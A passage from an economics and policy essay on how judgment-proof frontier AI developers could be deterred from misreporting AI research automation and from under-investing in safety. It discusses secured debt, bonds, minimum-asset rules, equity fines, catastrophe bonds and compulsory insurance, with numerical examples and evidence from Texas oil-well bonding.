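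Exposing a lie can also reduce how much a regulator can collect. Suppose a developer has a market value of $1,200 billion, consisting of $200 billion in cash and $1,000 billion in expected profits. Auditors then find that it concealed how far it had automated its research. The regulator orders a pause, some customers leave, and the expected profits fall to $300 billion. The company is now worth $500 billion, so the regulator could not collect a $600 billion fine in full, even though the developer was worth twice that before the audit.

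The owners have lost $700 billion before paying any fine, but only part of that loss is a penalty for lying. Suppose an honest report would also have brought a pause and cut the expected profits to $400 billion. Telling the truth would then have cost the owners $600 billion, so lying cost them only $100 billion more. The other $600 billion of the fall in share value removes a gain that depended on the lie. A regulator that counted the full $700 billion as a penalty would greatly overestimate deterrence.

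### Owners who also lose their future profits

Expected profits can still make a developer more careful, even though victims can't collect them. Shavell's model counts only the assets that a firm would lose in paying damages. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric (2017), in *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress*, also consider the future profits that the owners would lose if the firm failed. Because the owners want to keep those profits, the firm may take more care than the standard judgment-proof model predicts.

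In the earlier example of a $5,000 billion disaster, a developer with $200 billion in assets spent $1 billion on care, which left a 1% chance of disaster. If a disaster would also cost the developer's owners $1,000 billion in future profits, they would have $1,200 billion to lose. The developer would then spend $3.9 billion on care, lowering the chance of disaster to about 0.4%. That spending is still below the $9 billion that would be best for society, but it is a large improvement and doesn't require paying victims more.

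The motive remains even if the business would survive bankruptcy. Creditors may keep a bankrupt company running because it is worth more that way, but the old shareholders usually lose most or all of their stake. Anthropic's founders each held shares worth more than $20 billion after the offering, so they would have a great deal to lose. Some of them, as directors of a public benefit corporation, may also care about safety for reasons other than profit.

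A disaster that hurts only strangers may reduce a developer's future profits less than one that hurts customers. Trout argues that firms have an additional market incentive to avoid accidents involving their own customers, who may stop buying. For example, a developer whose AI system corrupts users' files will lose business whatever the courts do. But if the system helps someone make a weapon, it might still suit its other users, and the owners might then keep their future profits unless the law took them away.

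### When losing the race is the nearer danger

The same desire to survive can make a developer less careful if it is more likely to fail commercially than to cause a disaster, because spending money and time on care may reduce its chance of staying in business. Evans and Gilpatric also allow for this case, in which a firm takes less care than the standard model predicts.

Suppose two developers each have $200 billion in assets and expect future profits of $1,000 billion. The leader is so far ahead that care has no cost beyond the money spent on it, so it spends $3.9 billion. The other developer is in a close race for second place. Every $1 billion it spends on care also delays its next model, which cuts its chance of keeping its customers by one percentage point, an expected loss of $10 billion. It therefore spends only about $0.5 billion on care, half of what it would have spent if its owners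 had considered only its $200 billion in assets.

A larger prize widens the gap between them. If each expected $5,000 billion in future profits, the secure leader would spend about $9.2 billion on care, slightly more than is best for society. For the developer in the close race, a percentage point would be worth $50 billion, so it would spend only about $0.4 billion on care. If spending so little lets the second developer catch up, the leader will also be in a close race and have the same reason to spend less.

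Bond investors see some risk that Anthropic will fail. Fund managers expect a credit rating one or two notches below investment grade, Hindustan Times reports, and some junior debt from its financing deals has traded at yields above 10%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. But he considers the company profitable and its prospects very good. Anthropic's large cash reserve should let it pay for precautions without running out of money, though a rival could still release a better model first.

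Anthropic also warns investors in its registration statement that using AI to speed up research may cause its models to advance faster than its safety work, the Arizona Daily Star reports. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, the company believes it cannot give up the activity that a regulator most wants to measure.

The motive to survive affects a developer's gain from misreporting as well as its spending on care. Suppose a developer expects $1,000 billion in future profits if it stays in the race, and an honest report would lead to a pause that lowers its chance of staying in by ten percentage points. A lie that avoids the pause is then worth $100 billion. If the regulator can take only the developer's $200 billion in assets and the business carries on, it needs a 50% chance of detection to deter the lie. If the owners also lose the business, they lose $1,200 billion when caught, and a detection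 chance of about 8% is enough. The survival motive can therefore make audits and fines much more effective, but only if the law permits a ruinous fine and the developer believes the government would impose it.

### Borrowing against the company's assets

A firm can also reduce what it has to lose, which economists call strategic judgment-proofing when the aim is to avoid paying victims. One method is secured debt, which gives the lender a claim on particular assets, or their value, ahead of unsecured creditors such as accident victims.

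Suppose the developer with $200 billion borrows $150 billion against everything it owns and pays the money to its shareholders. It still has $200 billion in assets, but if a disaster happens, the lender takes the first $150 billion and leaves $50 billion for the victims. The shareholders keep the $150 billion they received. In the earlier example, a developer with only $50 billion to lose spent nothing on care. If this developer does the same, the chance of disaster doubles from 1% to 2%. The victims' expected compensation falls from $2 billion to $1 billion, while the expected harm rises from $50 billion to $100 billion.

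The owners save $2 billion on average, because they no longer spend $1 billion on care and expect to lose $1 billion less in damages. The lender has no reason to object, since it will be repaid even after a disaster if the assets keep their value. Misreporting also becomes harder to deter, because the regulator now needs a 6% chance of detecting a lie worth $3 billion, up from 1.5%.

Yeon-Koo Che and Kathryn Spier's *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (2008) studies an entrepreneur who must raise money for a business that may injure bystanders. It finds that he borrows more than is good for society, because secured debt shields assets from the victims. But if the amount he borrows is fixed, secured debt makes him more careful than unsecured debt or selling shares would. An unsecured lender shares any losses with the victims, so it charges more interest. The entrepreneur keeps less of the profit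 when nothing goes wrong, so he has less reason to prevent an accident.

This complicates the obvious remedy of paying victims before secured lenders. Che and Spier find that this change would stop excessive borrowing but also weaken the incentive to take care, for the same reason. The law already limits the cruder forms of the scheme. US courts can reverse payments to shareholders that leave a company insolvent or with too little capital for its business, but usually only for a few years after the payment. They may also be reluctant to conclude that a company was undercapitalised because it couldn't cover a disaster whose probability nobody could estimate.

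Anthropic's accounts show little sign of such a scheme. The company has raised money from shareholders instead of paying money out to them, and its one large secured loan is a $15 billion credit line. The Business Times reports that the lenders will release the collateral if two of the three main rating agencies rate the company investment-grade.

Anthropic's creditors could not claim much of the computing hardware it will use. Separate companies have arranged to borrow $35 billion and $63 billion to buy chips and other equipment, which they will lease to Anthropic. If Anthropic went bankrupt, those companies would still own the equipment, and their lenders would have the first claim on it. These arrangements are meant to finance hardware, and victims would be no better off if Anthropic had bought the same equipment with its own secured loans. But a court would be wrong to count the $98 billion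 of equipment among Anthropic's assets just because it runs Anthropic's models.

### Moving the risk to a smaller company

Limited liability also protects companies that own shares in other companies. A developer can set up a subsidiary with few assets to carry out a dangerous activity, or pay an independent contractor to do it. Victims can sue the subsidiary or contractor, but they can recover damages from the developer only if the law holds it responsible for its own conduct or lets them disregard the separation between the two companies.

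Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, looked for signs of this in the US economy. Courts had become more willing to hold firms liable for diseases that appear many years after exposure to a dangerous substance, but a small firm might no longer exist when its former workers fell ill. Ringleb and Wiggins compared industries by how hazardous they were and estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. They inferred firms' motives from where small companies multiplied, so other differences between hazardous and safe industries could explain some of the increase.

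A frontier developer would find it hard to train its main model in a subsidiary with no money, because suppliers would ask the parent to guarantee payment and the finished model would be a valuable asset. It would be easier to outsource a particular experiment to a company with few assets. Suppose a developer pays a contractor with $20 million in assets to run autonomous research agents, and one of them causes $10 billion of damage. The victims can collect 0.2% of their losses from the contractor. To get more, they must show that the developer was itself at fault, for example because it chose an incompetent contractor or gave unsafe instructions.

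Reporting duties are easier to protect from this tactic than damages claims are. California's law counts the revenue of affiliated companies in deciding whether a developer is large, so a large developer cannot escape its duties just by moving its models into a company with no revenue. But the fine would still fall on the company that broke the law, and if that company is a subsidiary with few assets, the regulator could collect little.

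Better evidence on how firms respond to such protection comes from *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 US Supreme Court decision about who must pay to clean up polluted land. Before it, some federal appeals courts had held parent companies responsible for a subsidiary's pollution if they controlled the subsidiary, or even just had the power to. Others had required much more. The Supreme Court ruled that even a parent that owns and controls a subsidiary must pay only if it ran the polluting facility itself, or if a court has grounds to disregard the separation between the two companies.

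This ruling changed the law more in some parts of the country than in others. Pat Akey and Ian Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) used that difference to compare toxic emissions from subsidiaries' plants before and after 1998. Plants whose parent companies had gained protection increased their emissions by 5% to 9% relative to plants where the ruling made less difference. They did not appear to be producing more, and the evidence pointed to lower investment in equipment that reduces pollution.

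This supports the prediction that firms take less care when their owners have less to lose. The comparison is more convincing than one between hazardous and safe industries because a court ruling caused the change, not the firms' own decisions. An increase of 5% to 9% is far from the collapse in care that the simplest model can produce. The plants still faced environmental regulators, and the subsidiaries could still lose their own assets. Pollution happens every day and leaves measurable traces, so these results are weak evidence of how much a developer would cut spending on preventing a disaster that has never happened.

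### Governments that need the company to survive

A government that can legally take everything a company owns may still choose not to. After the US government prosecuted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, the firm collapsed and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction three years later. In 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges might harm the national or even the world economy. He later said that no bank was too big to prosecute.

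Some official rules allow for the same restraint. Under the US sentencing guidelines, a court can reduce a company's fine if the company can't pay it even in instalments, but only as far as needed to avoid seriously endangering the company's survival. The European Commission's guidelines on competition fines allow a reduction in exceptional cases where the fine would irretrievably endanger a company and make its assets worthless. Such rules protect workers and customers, but companies can also see from them in advance that the government may choose not to bankrupt them.

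Governments have several reasons to keep a frontier developer in business. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Google and Amazon each expect about $110 billion from their computing contracts with it, and chipmakers have guaranteed billions of dollars in loans for hardware that AI companies rent. One developer's failure could therefore spread to its suppliers and their lenders. An army or intelligence service that relied on a developer's models might be even more reluctant to see it fail, though dependence does not guarantee good relations. Moran notes that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over military use of its models.

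Trout lists a related problem, charity hazard, in which the prospect of a government bailout limits what a firm expects to lose. Expecting a reduced fine affects the firm's decisions in the same way. If a developer has $200 billion but expects a fine of at most $50 billion, it will decide how much to spend on care, and whether to report truthfully, as if only $50 billion could be collected.

The developer that could gain $100 billion by avoiding a pause would be deterred by a detection chance of about 8% if it believed that a proven lie would cost its owners the entire business. If it expects to lose no more than $50 billion and keep the business, no amount of auditing will deter it. Expecting to keep the business also removes much of the survival motive, since the owners no longer fear losing their future profits. A developer can make keeping the business more likely by becoming more useful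 to the government, which it already has commercial reasons to do.

But a government can keep a business running without protecting its owners. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the US government financed a new company that took over the best factories and brands, and the old shareholders lost almost everything. A developer's models, staff and computing contracts could in principle pass to new owners in the same way. Customers could then keep using the models, so the government would have less reason to spare the people who had profited from the lie.

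## Bonds, minimum assets and fines paid in shares

A developer may borrow against its assets, count on the government to spare it, or spend its cash before a regulator can prove that it lied. A regulator can guard against all three by taking the money in advance. One way is to require a bond, a sum that the firm sets aside and loses if a defined event happens.

### Paying the penalty in advance

Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to post a $15 billion bond before it files its first report on AI research automation. The developer transfers the cash to an account that a bank holds for the regulator. If a court finds that the developer misreported, the bank pays the $15 billion to the government. Otherwise the developer gets its money back, with interest, once the regulator can no longer challenge its reports.

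While the bank holds the money, the developer can't spend it or pay it out to shareholders, and its lenders can't claim it first. A bond may also make the government less lenient, because losing the money is unlikely to bankrupt a company that has already managed without it.

A bond resembles the refundable levy discussed earlier but is better for honest firms, because they get their money back even if the regulator never audits them.

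A bond can't exceed what the developer can raise, and it doesn't by itself raise the legal limit on fines. If the bond only guarantees payment of a fine, and California caps that fine at $1 million, the regulator must return anything above that. For the regulator to keep the whole bond, the statute would have to make its forfeiture a separate penalty. A US developer would probably challenge that penalty under the Excessive Fines Clause, because the Supreme Court applied the clause to a forfeiture in *Bajakajian*.

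The developer might not have to deposit cash. Texas requires oil producers to secure the cost of plugging their wells with cash, a bond or a letter of credit, according to McFarland's blog on oil and gas law. A frontier developer could likewise pay a surety company to guarantee the $15 billion. If the developer forfeited the bond, the surety would pay the regulator and then demand the money from the developer.

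Such a guarantee protects the regulator but doesn't make a poor developer lose more. If the surety pays $15 billion on behalf of a developer that owns $5 billion, the developer loses $5 billion and the surety loses the other $10 billion. The surety therefore has a reason to ask for collateral or to check the developer's reports itself.

### The yearly cost of a bond

The bond and any other fine must total $15 billion to deter a lie that gains the developer $3 billion and has a 20% chance of being detected. If tying up capital costs the developer 5% a year more than the deposit earns, a bond of that size costs even an honest developer $750 million a year.

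Large fines are costly when developers have to post them in advance, whereas Becker's case for large fines and few audits relied on their costing almost nothing to announce. Raising the chance of detection from 20% to 60% would cut the necessary bond to $5 billion and its yearly cost to $250 million. With five developers, this would save $2.5 billion a year, which would pay for a lot of auditing.

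The bond also has to cover every report the regulator could still challenge. In the earlier example, eight false quarterly reports gained the developer a total of $24 billion. At a 20% chance of detection, the bond would have to be $120 billion and would cost $6 billion a year. If the regulator checked each report before the next one was due, the bond could stay at $15 billion.

A bond adds cost but no deterrence if the developer would have paid the fine anyway. Anthropic, for example, could pay $15 billion today without a bond, though it might have much less cash by the time a regulator won its case. Bonds are most useful for companies that may be much poorer by then, but these companies may also find it hardest to raise the money.

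### Losing the bond for a lie or for a disaster

A law could instead make the developer forfeit its bond if one of its models causes a disaster. This would be a poor way to deter false reports, because most lies lead to no disaster and an honest developer can also cause one.

In the earlier example, the chance of disaster was 1% if the developer lied and 0.2% if it told the truth and took the care that the regulator ordered, so lying raised the chance by 0.8 percentage points. If the developer forfeits its bond only after a disaster, deterring a lie worth $3 billion takes a bond of $375 billion. This is 25 times the bond for a proven misreport, and more than the developer owns.

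Such a bond also wouldn't make the developer more careful. A developer with $200 billion already expects to lose everything in a $5,000 billion disaster, and setting part of the money aside doesn't add to that loss. The bond only stops the developer from reducing what it has to lose, for example by paying its cash to shareholders.

A bond makes the penalty easier to collect, but it doesn't raise the chance of proving that a developer misreported. Misreporting is usually harder to prove than the occurrence of a disaster.

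If the regulator could declare the bond forfeit itself, it would win more cases, but it would probably also punish more honest mistakes, especially if it could keep the money. A court would be more careful but slower, though the developer would have less reason to drag out the case, since keeping $15 billion in the account would cost it $750 million a year. A legislature could instead give the decision to an independent tribunal with a fixed deadline and send any forfeited money to the treasury.

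### Minimum assets

Regulators could instead let a developer keep its money but require it to show that it owns enough. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) analyses a rule that bars people from a dangerous activity unless their assets reach a set minimum.

The minimum-assets rule raises the average level of care by excluding the developers who take the least care because they have the least to lose. It doesn't make the remaining developers more careful. In the example of the $5,000 billion disaster, a developer with $50 billion spends nothing on care and causes an expected loss of $100 billion. A minimum of $200 billion would exclude that developer, but one with exactly $200 billion would still spend only $1 billion on care.

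Some of the excluded projects would have been worthwhile. Excluding the smaller developer's project saves society $60 billion if its benefits would be $40 billion, but costs society $20 billion if they would be $120 billion.

Shavell shows that a minimum asset requirement improves on having no rule only if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care. The best minimum is always lower than the full harm, because someone who could pay for almost all of the harm already has nearly the right incentives. Excluding such people would mostly prevent activity that was worth its risks.

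The smaller developer might also be able to raise another $150 billion from investors. It would then have as much to lose as the larger one and would take as much care. Shavell's model treats assets as fixed, but he notes that the best minimum is higher if firms can raise more. Minimum-asset laws often also let a firm cover a shortfall with insurance.

A regulator can make sure it collects a $15 billion fine by requiring developers to hold at least $15 billion in assets, however large the possible disaster. This would exclude far fewer firms than a minimum based on the harm. It would also be cheaper for the developer than a bond, because the developer could keep using the money. But a developer that meets the minimum when it gets its licence may no longer meet it when the auditors finish, so the regulator would have to check its assets regularly. The regulator would also have to exclude any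 assets that a lender could claim first.

### Fines paid in shares

A court can't seize the expected profits that make up much of a frontier developer's market value. Coffee (2022) defends the equity fine, which he first proposed decades ago, as a way around this problem. A court orders the company to issue new shares to a compensation fund for crime victims, and the fund's trustee sells them.

In Coffee's example, a company worth $20 billion is fined $4 billion. It has 80 million shares worth $250 each, and it pays the fine by issuing another 20 million to the fund, which then owns 20% of the company. Each share is now worth $200, so the old shareholders have lost $4 billion, but the company keeps all its cash and can pay its staff and creditors as before.

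Coffee argues that judges avoid cash fines large enough to deter because they don't want to destroy a large company. He cites the bank Standard Chartered, which gained about $7 billion from illegal transactions with Iranian clients and paid $674 million in penalties. If the chance of detection was 25%, deterrence would have required a fine of $28 billion, which he thinks would almost certainly have bankrupted the bank. Atkinson (2024) notes that no systematic evidence relates fines to job losses, so it is unclear how much the employees of a fined company usually suffer.

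The main advantage of fining frontier developers in shares is that the fine can exceed the cash they have. Deterring a lie worth $100 billion with a 20% chance of detection requires a fine of $500 billion. Anthropic could have paid less than half of that from its cash after the share offering, but the fine would have been about 38% of its market value after the first day of trading. Each of its founders held shares worth more than $20 billion, so each would have lost more than $7 billion. An equity fine can therefore penalize the people who run a company if they own a lot of it, but not for shares they have already sold.

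A fine paid in shares is worth less if the company's value falls when the lie comes to light, because Coffee sets the number of shares using the company's value before the scandal. In an earlier example, the exposure of a lie cut a developer's value from $1,200 billion to $500 billion. A $240 billion fine would give the fund a 20% stake based on the old value, but that stake would be worth only $100 billion after the fall. The court would have to take 48% of the company to collect the full amount.

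Coffee also suggests that the law could cap an equity fine at twice the gain or twice the loss to victims. Like the similar cap in US criminal law, this would not deter a lie with less than a 50% chance of detection unless the lie caused large losses.

Shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be hard to sell quickly without driving down the price. Until the trustee had sold them, a public fund would own much of a company that the government regulates, and it would profit if the regulator was lenient. Coffee would require the trustee to diversify, so that the fund didn't run the company indefinitely. OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, so a court would also have to estimate their value.

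Atkinson's *Corporate Sanctions and Capital Structure* discusses making companies issue shares to pay for sanctions. If a developer sold the new shares to investors and paid the fine in cash, the government would never own part of the developer. But if the developer later used its own cash to buy back shares, its creditors would be little better off than if it had paid the fine from its reserves.

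An equity fine does little for the victims of a disaster that ruins the company, because the new shares would be worth almost nothing. It is better suited to punishing a lie while the company is still healthy. Coffee reports that several countries, including Scotland and Australia, have studied the idea and drafted legislation, but he doesn't expect the United States to adopt it.

### Texas oil wells

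The best evidence on compulsory bonds comes from oil and gas. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a 2001 Texas law that made it harder for producers to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy by requiring each of them to provide a bond or similar security. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set premiums according to a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

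The rule applied to each firm from the date it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose when to comply. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of firms that already had a bond with that of firms that didn't need one yet. For exits and environmental damage, he mainly compared the periods before and after the change.

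A fifth of the firms had annual revenue below about $27,000, according to Boomhower's online appendix. The rule raised the share of firms leaving the industry in a year from roughly 10% to 16%. Among the smallest fifth, 28% left in the year the rule took effect, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the figure stayed at about 7%. Small firms that acquired a bond also cut their output by about 5%, but larger producers with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

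Environmental damage fell sharply. Firms that left the industry abandoned 65% fewer unplugged wells for each lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) fell by 69% relative to the amount of drilling. Some of the decline could have been part of a wider trend, so Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana and found that blowouts fell by 51% on that measure.

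These effects are large and came partly from the exit of the worst firms, as Shavell's model of minimum assets would predict. Texas already put the state ahead of secured lenders when an oil producer went bankrupt, so the bond helped even where firms couldn't use secured debt to avoid paying for environmental damage.

The Texas results make a good case for requiring bonds from small AI companies, such as the contractor with $20 million in assets that ran autonomous research agents for a developer. They are much weaker evidence about frontier developers, because the largest oil producers hardly responded. The Texas bonds also covered the cost of plugging wells, and an inspector can check whether a well has been plugged far more easily than whether a report on research automation is accurate.

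The law also did not solve the problem permanently. By April 2026 Texas had more than 12,000 orphaned wells (abandoned wells with no known or solvent owner), 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026). A campaigner quoted there says that producers sell old wells to smaller and smaller companies, some of which go out of business before plugging them.

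### Bonds that were too small

Bonds for wells on federal land were far too small to make companies clean up. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) cites an official finding that the government held an average bond of $2,122 per well in 2019, while restoring a well site cost about $71,000. A company that abandoned an average well therefore saved almost $69,000. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes Remnant, a company that acquired several hundred old wells after 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years.

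The minimum bond for a single lease, $10,000, had not changed since 1960, and the $25,000 minimum for all of a company's leases in one state had not changed since 1951. The Biden administration raised the minimums by 1,400% or more. Sonntag (2025), in *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil*, reports complaints that this would drive out small producers, and Wyoming set up a $45 million pool to help them get bonds. Such help keeps small firms in business, but if public money covers the bond, the firm has less of its own to lose. The federal government has since proposed returning to the old minimums.

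In coal mining, some bonds have had no money behind them. US law requires mining companies to guarantee that they will restore the land, but it allows states to accept a financially strong company's own promise, known as a self-bond. Three of the largest coal producers, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, used self-bonds and went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. The companies later agreed to replace their self-bonds with outside guarantees, but for a time the states had only the promises of bankrupt companies. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition*, a law review article, describes dozens of other mines in the mountains of Kentucky, called "zombie" mines, that remain unrestored.

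A legislature that accepted self-bonds from developers worth more than $1 trillion would repeat the mistake, since a developer's value could collapse when auditors exposed a false report. A bond fixed in dollars would also soon be too small. If a developer's revenue grows tenfold and the gain from lying grows with it, the bond has to grow tenfold too.

### AI catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers use catastrophe bonds, as insurers already do for hurricanes and earthquakes, to cover disaster losses with investors' money. A developer sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, which sells bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined disaster happens before the bonds mature, the vehicle uses the money to pay for losses. Otherwise, the investors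 get their money back.

The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a further four to six times that amount because the risk is so uncertain. The coupon would then be 10% to 14%. Five developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would pay for only a thousandth of a $5 trillion disaster.

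The trigger is the event that releases the money. It could be a court award against the developer, which is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but it is hard to choose one that reliably indicates a catastrophe. Using total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments over which company was responsible, but it would give each company less reason to be careful. The article suggests that a measurable event could freeze the money until a court confirmed liability.

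Because the money belongs to investors, the developer loses none of it in a disaster and so has less reason to take care, a problem known as moral hazard. To counter this, the proposal ties the coupon to an independent rating of each developer's safety practices. But on $500 million of cover, a 14% coupon costs only $20 million a year more than a 10% coupon, which gives a developer little reason to accept a pause that costs it $3 billion.

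Catastrophe bonds might do more for a regulator by producing information. Developers would have to publish measures of risk and admit outside auditors, and investors who could lose their whole investment would have a reason to study the results. Shareholders may be pleased that AI does much of a developer's research, but catastrophe bond investors might demand a higher coupon because of it. A regulator could compare what the developer told each group.

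The article adds that a lack of buyers for the bonds would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also avoid the bonds because they couldn't estimate the risk, or because an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares at the same time.

A bond triggered by harm pays out too late to punish a false report. A developer that understates its automation avoids the pause and gains its $3 billion immediately. A disaster may follow years later or never, and if it does, the investors lose their money while the developer keeps its gain. A bond triggered by a proven misreport would pay out sooner, but the investors would still bear the loss, so it would in effect insure the developer against a fine. Shavell notes that the law already bars insurance against criminal fines and certain civil penalties.

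## Mandatory insurance and industry pools

A developer that could not pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one, because most of the premium would protect other people. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 faces a liability of $100,000. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would insure the $70,000 he could not pay anyway, so he is unlikely to buy the policy unless the law requires him to.

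### Why developers would not insure by choice

In the earlier example, a developer with $200 billion in collectable assets faces a possible $5,000 billion disaster. If the figures cover a single year, the developer spends $1 billion on care and expects to lose $2 billion in damages, a total of $3 billion. An insurer might offer full cover at a fair price, meaning a premium equal to its expected payout, and charge careful developers less. If the developer bought this cover, it would do best to spend $9 billion on care and $10 billion on the premium. Insurance would therefore cost it $16 billion a year more than going without.

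In Shavell's model, people who are indifferent to risk buy no insurance if they could not pay for the whole harm. People who dislike risk buy none if their assets are below a critical level and full cover if their assets are above it. When insurers can't observe how much care people take, the critical level is higher, and people above it buy only partial cover, because an insurer would assume that a fully insured person took no care and set the premium on that basis.

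A company whose shareholders hold many other investments should be close to indifferent about buying insurance. Trout notes that large companies often buy it anyway, partly because insurers are good at handling claims and preventing losses.

Under a negligence rule, nobody in Shavell's model buys insurance, because it is cheaper to take the required care and owe nothing. Real courts are less predictable than those in the model, so a cautious firm might still want insurance in case a court found its precautions inadequate.

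### From an unpayable loss to a yearly premium

A mandate makes the firm pay in advance for harm that it could not pay for afterwards. Shavell illustrated this in 2005 with a person who has $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to pay $1,000. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a $5,000 premium, which he can afford. He also gains more by being careful, provided the insurer can see that he is. Lowering the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point would save him $100 if he were uninsured, but would cut his premium by $500 if he were insured.

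The usual rule requires a firm's cover and remaining assets together to reach a set sum. If that sum is the full $5,000 billion, the results for the developer with $200 billion are as follows, with money in billions of dollars:

| | Care | Premium | Chance of disaster | Developer's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 1 | 0 | 1% | 3 |
| Compulsory insurance, insurer observes care | 9 | 9.6 | 0.2% | 19 |
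| Compulsory insurance, insurer cannot observe care | 0.7 | 57.6 | 1.2% | 60 |

If the insurer can observe how much care the developer takes, the developer takes the right amount, because every improvement in safety lowers its premium. If the insurer can't, it charges the same premium whatever the developer does. The developer then stands to lose only its remaining assets, which the premium has cut from $200 billion to about $142 billion, so it takes less care than it did without insurance. If the law required cover for the whole $5,000 billion regardless of the developer's assets, the developer would lose nothing in a disaster and would spend nothing on care.

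The mandate would still discourage projects that aren't worth their risks. An uninsured developer goes ahead if its project would bring in more than $3 billion. With compulsory insurance and an insurer that can't observe care, the project would have to bring in $60 billion, its cost to society in that case. But a smaller company may be unable to pay the premium even for a worthwhile project, because the premium is due before the project earns money.

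Shavell concludes that minimum asset requirements may work better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't observe care, because the requirements don't weaken the incentives of firms that meet them. Trout cites later work by Kim and Koh that favours insurance when firms mainly control how much damage an accident does.

### What an insurer can find out

The developer has a strong reason to mislead its insurer. Suppose it claims to spend $9 billion on care but spends about $0.95 billion, and the insurer believes the claim and charges a premium of $9.6 billion. The developer pays $48 billion less than it would to an insurer that ignored such claims. The insurer's expected payout is $49 billion, on a policy that brought in $9.6 billion.

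This insurer would lose about $40 billion a year on average if it believed a false report, whereas a regulator would lose none of its own money. An insurer therefore has a strong reason to check reports, and it can refuse to cover a developer that won't allow inspections. But if it relies on the same self-reports as the regulator, it can be misled in the same way. Comparing what the developer told each of them wouldn't help much, because the developer wants to look safe to both. Comparing those reports with what it told investors would be a better check.

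Insurance mainly covers the harm from an accident, not the penalty for lying about the risk. Besides the legal limits on insuring fines, policies commonly exclude harm the policyholder causes on purpose. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, an insurer is not liable for a loss the policyholder wilfully caused. The insurer can also cancel a policy from the start if the policyholder misrepresented a material fact when buying it.

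Insurers can punish a lie by cancelling the policy. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack, Travelers said the company had used it only to protect its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy.

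After a disaster, though, cancellation hurts the victims more than a developer that could never have paid them. The developer in the example would lose its remaining $190 billion whether or not the policy was valid, but cancellation would take some $4,800 billion of cover from the victims. A law on compulsory insurance could make the insurer pay the victims and then seek repayment from the developer, as some motor insurance laws do. The insurer would recover little from a bankrupt developer, so it would need to discover the lie before the disaster. Cancellation then would hurt the developer much more if it couldn't legally operate without insurance.

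Inspections and warranties are the parts of an insurance contract most likely to make a developer more truthful. A warranty is a promise that the cover depends on. For example, a developer might warrant that people review all the code its models write for its own systems, and the insurer could check this against the logs. Such a promise is easier to disprove than a general assurance that the risk is low.

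American Nuclear Insurers, through which US insurers jointly cover nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers who inspect the plants regularly, and it adjusts its premiums to what they find. Cyber insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires, but Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that they now scan their customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud providers that already hold much of the information. An insurer might likewise require a developer to let its computing suppliers disclose how it uses their chips, which could reveal growth in automated research.

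An insurer may never tell the regulator what it finds, because it saves money whenever its customers owe less, even if nobody is safer. Trout describes lawyers provided by cyber insurers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. He recommends disclosure duties and no-fault liability, which would reduce the incentive to hide evidence. However, a developer would share less with an insurer that had to pass everything on to the regulator.

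The threat of losing cover could also discourage honesty inside a company. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who sits on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes use an internal report of a safety problem to deny cover to the company's directors, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. He thought this could help enforce a voluntary industry agreement on controls. But directors who expected to lose cover this way might prefer that staff didn't put such problems in writing.

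### When insurers make an industry safer

Trout's 2025 article examines when insurance reduces harm overall despite leaving firms with less to lose. Insurance can do so only if the firms were already taking too little care. Developers have reasons to take too little care besides being judgment-proof. Competitors can copy much of what a developer learns from safety research, so each developer does less of it than would be best for all. An accident at one company could also set back the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but each company would rather let the others pay to prevent such accidents. An insurer that covered several developers would benefit from research that made all of them safer.

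The insurer also needs the ability and the incentive to make its customers more careful. Trout finds that insurers put more effort into a few large policies than into many small ones, and people in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, have the best record. Clear and strict liability helps because it leaves less to dispute. An insurer without competitors may also invest more in prevention, since no rival can copy its methods and then undercut it.

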